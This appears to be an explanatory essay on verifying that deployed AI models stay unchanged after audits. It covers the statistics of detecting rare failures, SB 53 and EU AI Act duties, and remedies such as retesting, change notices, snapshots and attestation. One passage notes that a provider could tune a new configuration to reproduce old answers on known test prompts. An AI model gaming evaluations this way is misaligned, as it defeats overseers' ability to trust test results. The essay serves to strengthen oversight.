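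Leaderboard scores work badly for detecting rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 requests, and an update makes this ten times as common. At a million requests a day, harmful responses would rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, but a test with 500 requests would find no failures 61% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 requests without a failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one to three in 10,000, the tester needs about 78,000 requests on each date.

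Some failures also appear only under particular conditions. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so ordinary test requests would have missed it, however many were sent. A provider that recognizes the test prompts could also adjust a new configuration until it gives the old answers to them.

If the original audit sent only 500 requests, it did not rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, and confirming that the configuration is unchanged doesn't rule it out either. But a fixed configuration lets different groups combine their results. Sixty groups that each send it 500 requests have a combined test of 30,000. If the configuration may have changed between their tests, they can't safely add the results together.

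### What the law requires when a model changes

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of the largest models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. A large developer must also publish a justification when it materially changes its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages such risks. Ristea and Mavroudis summarize the law as requiring companies to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to an AI system, but these are separate duties in the statute as enacted. The law does not define how much modification of a model is substantial.

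The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, including the results of evaluations. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate these models and reduce the risks they find. The Act does not require a new test after every change.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to update a model's safety report when they have reason to believe that their grounds for accepting its risks no longer hold, for instance because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. If the reason is a deliberate change, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they also agree to send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

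These rules should cover a new round of training that makes a model much better at hacking. They are less likely to apply to a new parser, a different router or a faster inference engine, though these can also affect a tool-using agent. In both places, the company first judges whether a change is large enough to count, so people who rely on an old test may not be told about smaller changes.

### Comparing the remedies

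No single remedy covers every case, because some reveal a change in behavior and others a change in configuration.

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | Whether common behavior is still similar | Rare failures and short-lived faults |
| Change notices | When to retest, and which part changed | Changes the provider considers minor or does not know about |
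| Preserved snapshots | Whether an old result can be repeated | Changes in the software around the weights |
| Hardware attestation | Whether the tested configuration produced a reply | Whether a difference affects behavior |

Of these, retesting is the only one that outsiders can begin without the provider's help. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the test prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to check the result, and a private set that changes over time. If a provider has tuned a new configuration to the public prompts, the private results will change while the public results stay the same.

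Change notices take little effort to publish and would save testers many pointless reruns. A useful notice names the component that changed, the date, and the endpoints affected, even when the provider expects no difference. Notices would not have revealed Anthropic's August 2025 faults as they happened, because the company had not found them yet.

Preserved snapshots are most valuable after something has gone wrong, because an investigator can run the old and new versions on the same prompts and see whether a harmful response is new. For safety work, the provider would have to preserve the filters, system prompt and routing rules along with the weights. Keeping a dangerous old model available to the public would be a mistake, but an auditor could have private access.

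The strongest evidence of identity comes from attestation, in which secure hardware signs each reply with proof of the configuration that produced it. Attestation could have exposed the August routing fault if the misrouted replies had carried a different proof. But it depends on the provider to set up the hardware honestly, and it can't protect users from a provider that controls the whole system of proof. It would also flag every covered software update as a change, however harmless. If a regulator demanded a full audit after each update, that would greatly slow maintenance, including urgent security repairs.

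The size of the retest could reasonably depend on the kind of change. New weights, tools or safety filters would require repeating the relevant safety tests before release. A change to the serving software would require a short comparison with the old version on the same tasks, including long ones with many tool calls. If the results differed by more than the normal variation between repeated runs, a full retest would follow. Notices are enough for ordinary business uses. For a system whose rare failures could cause serious harm, the added cost of attestation is easier to justify, because retesting alone can't show that those failures have stayed rare.
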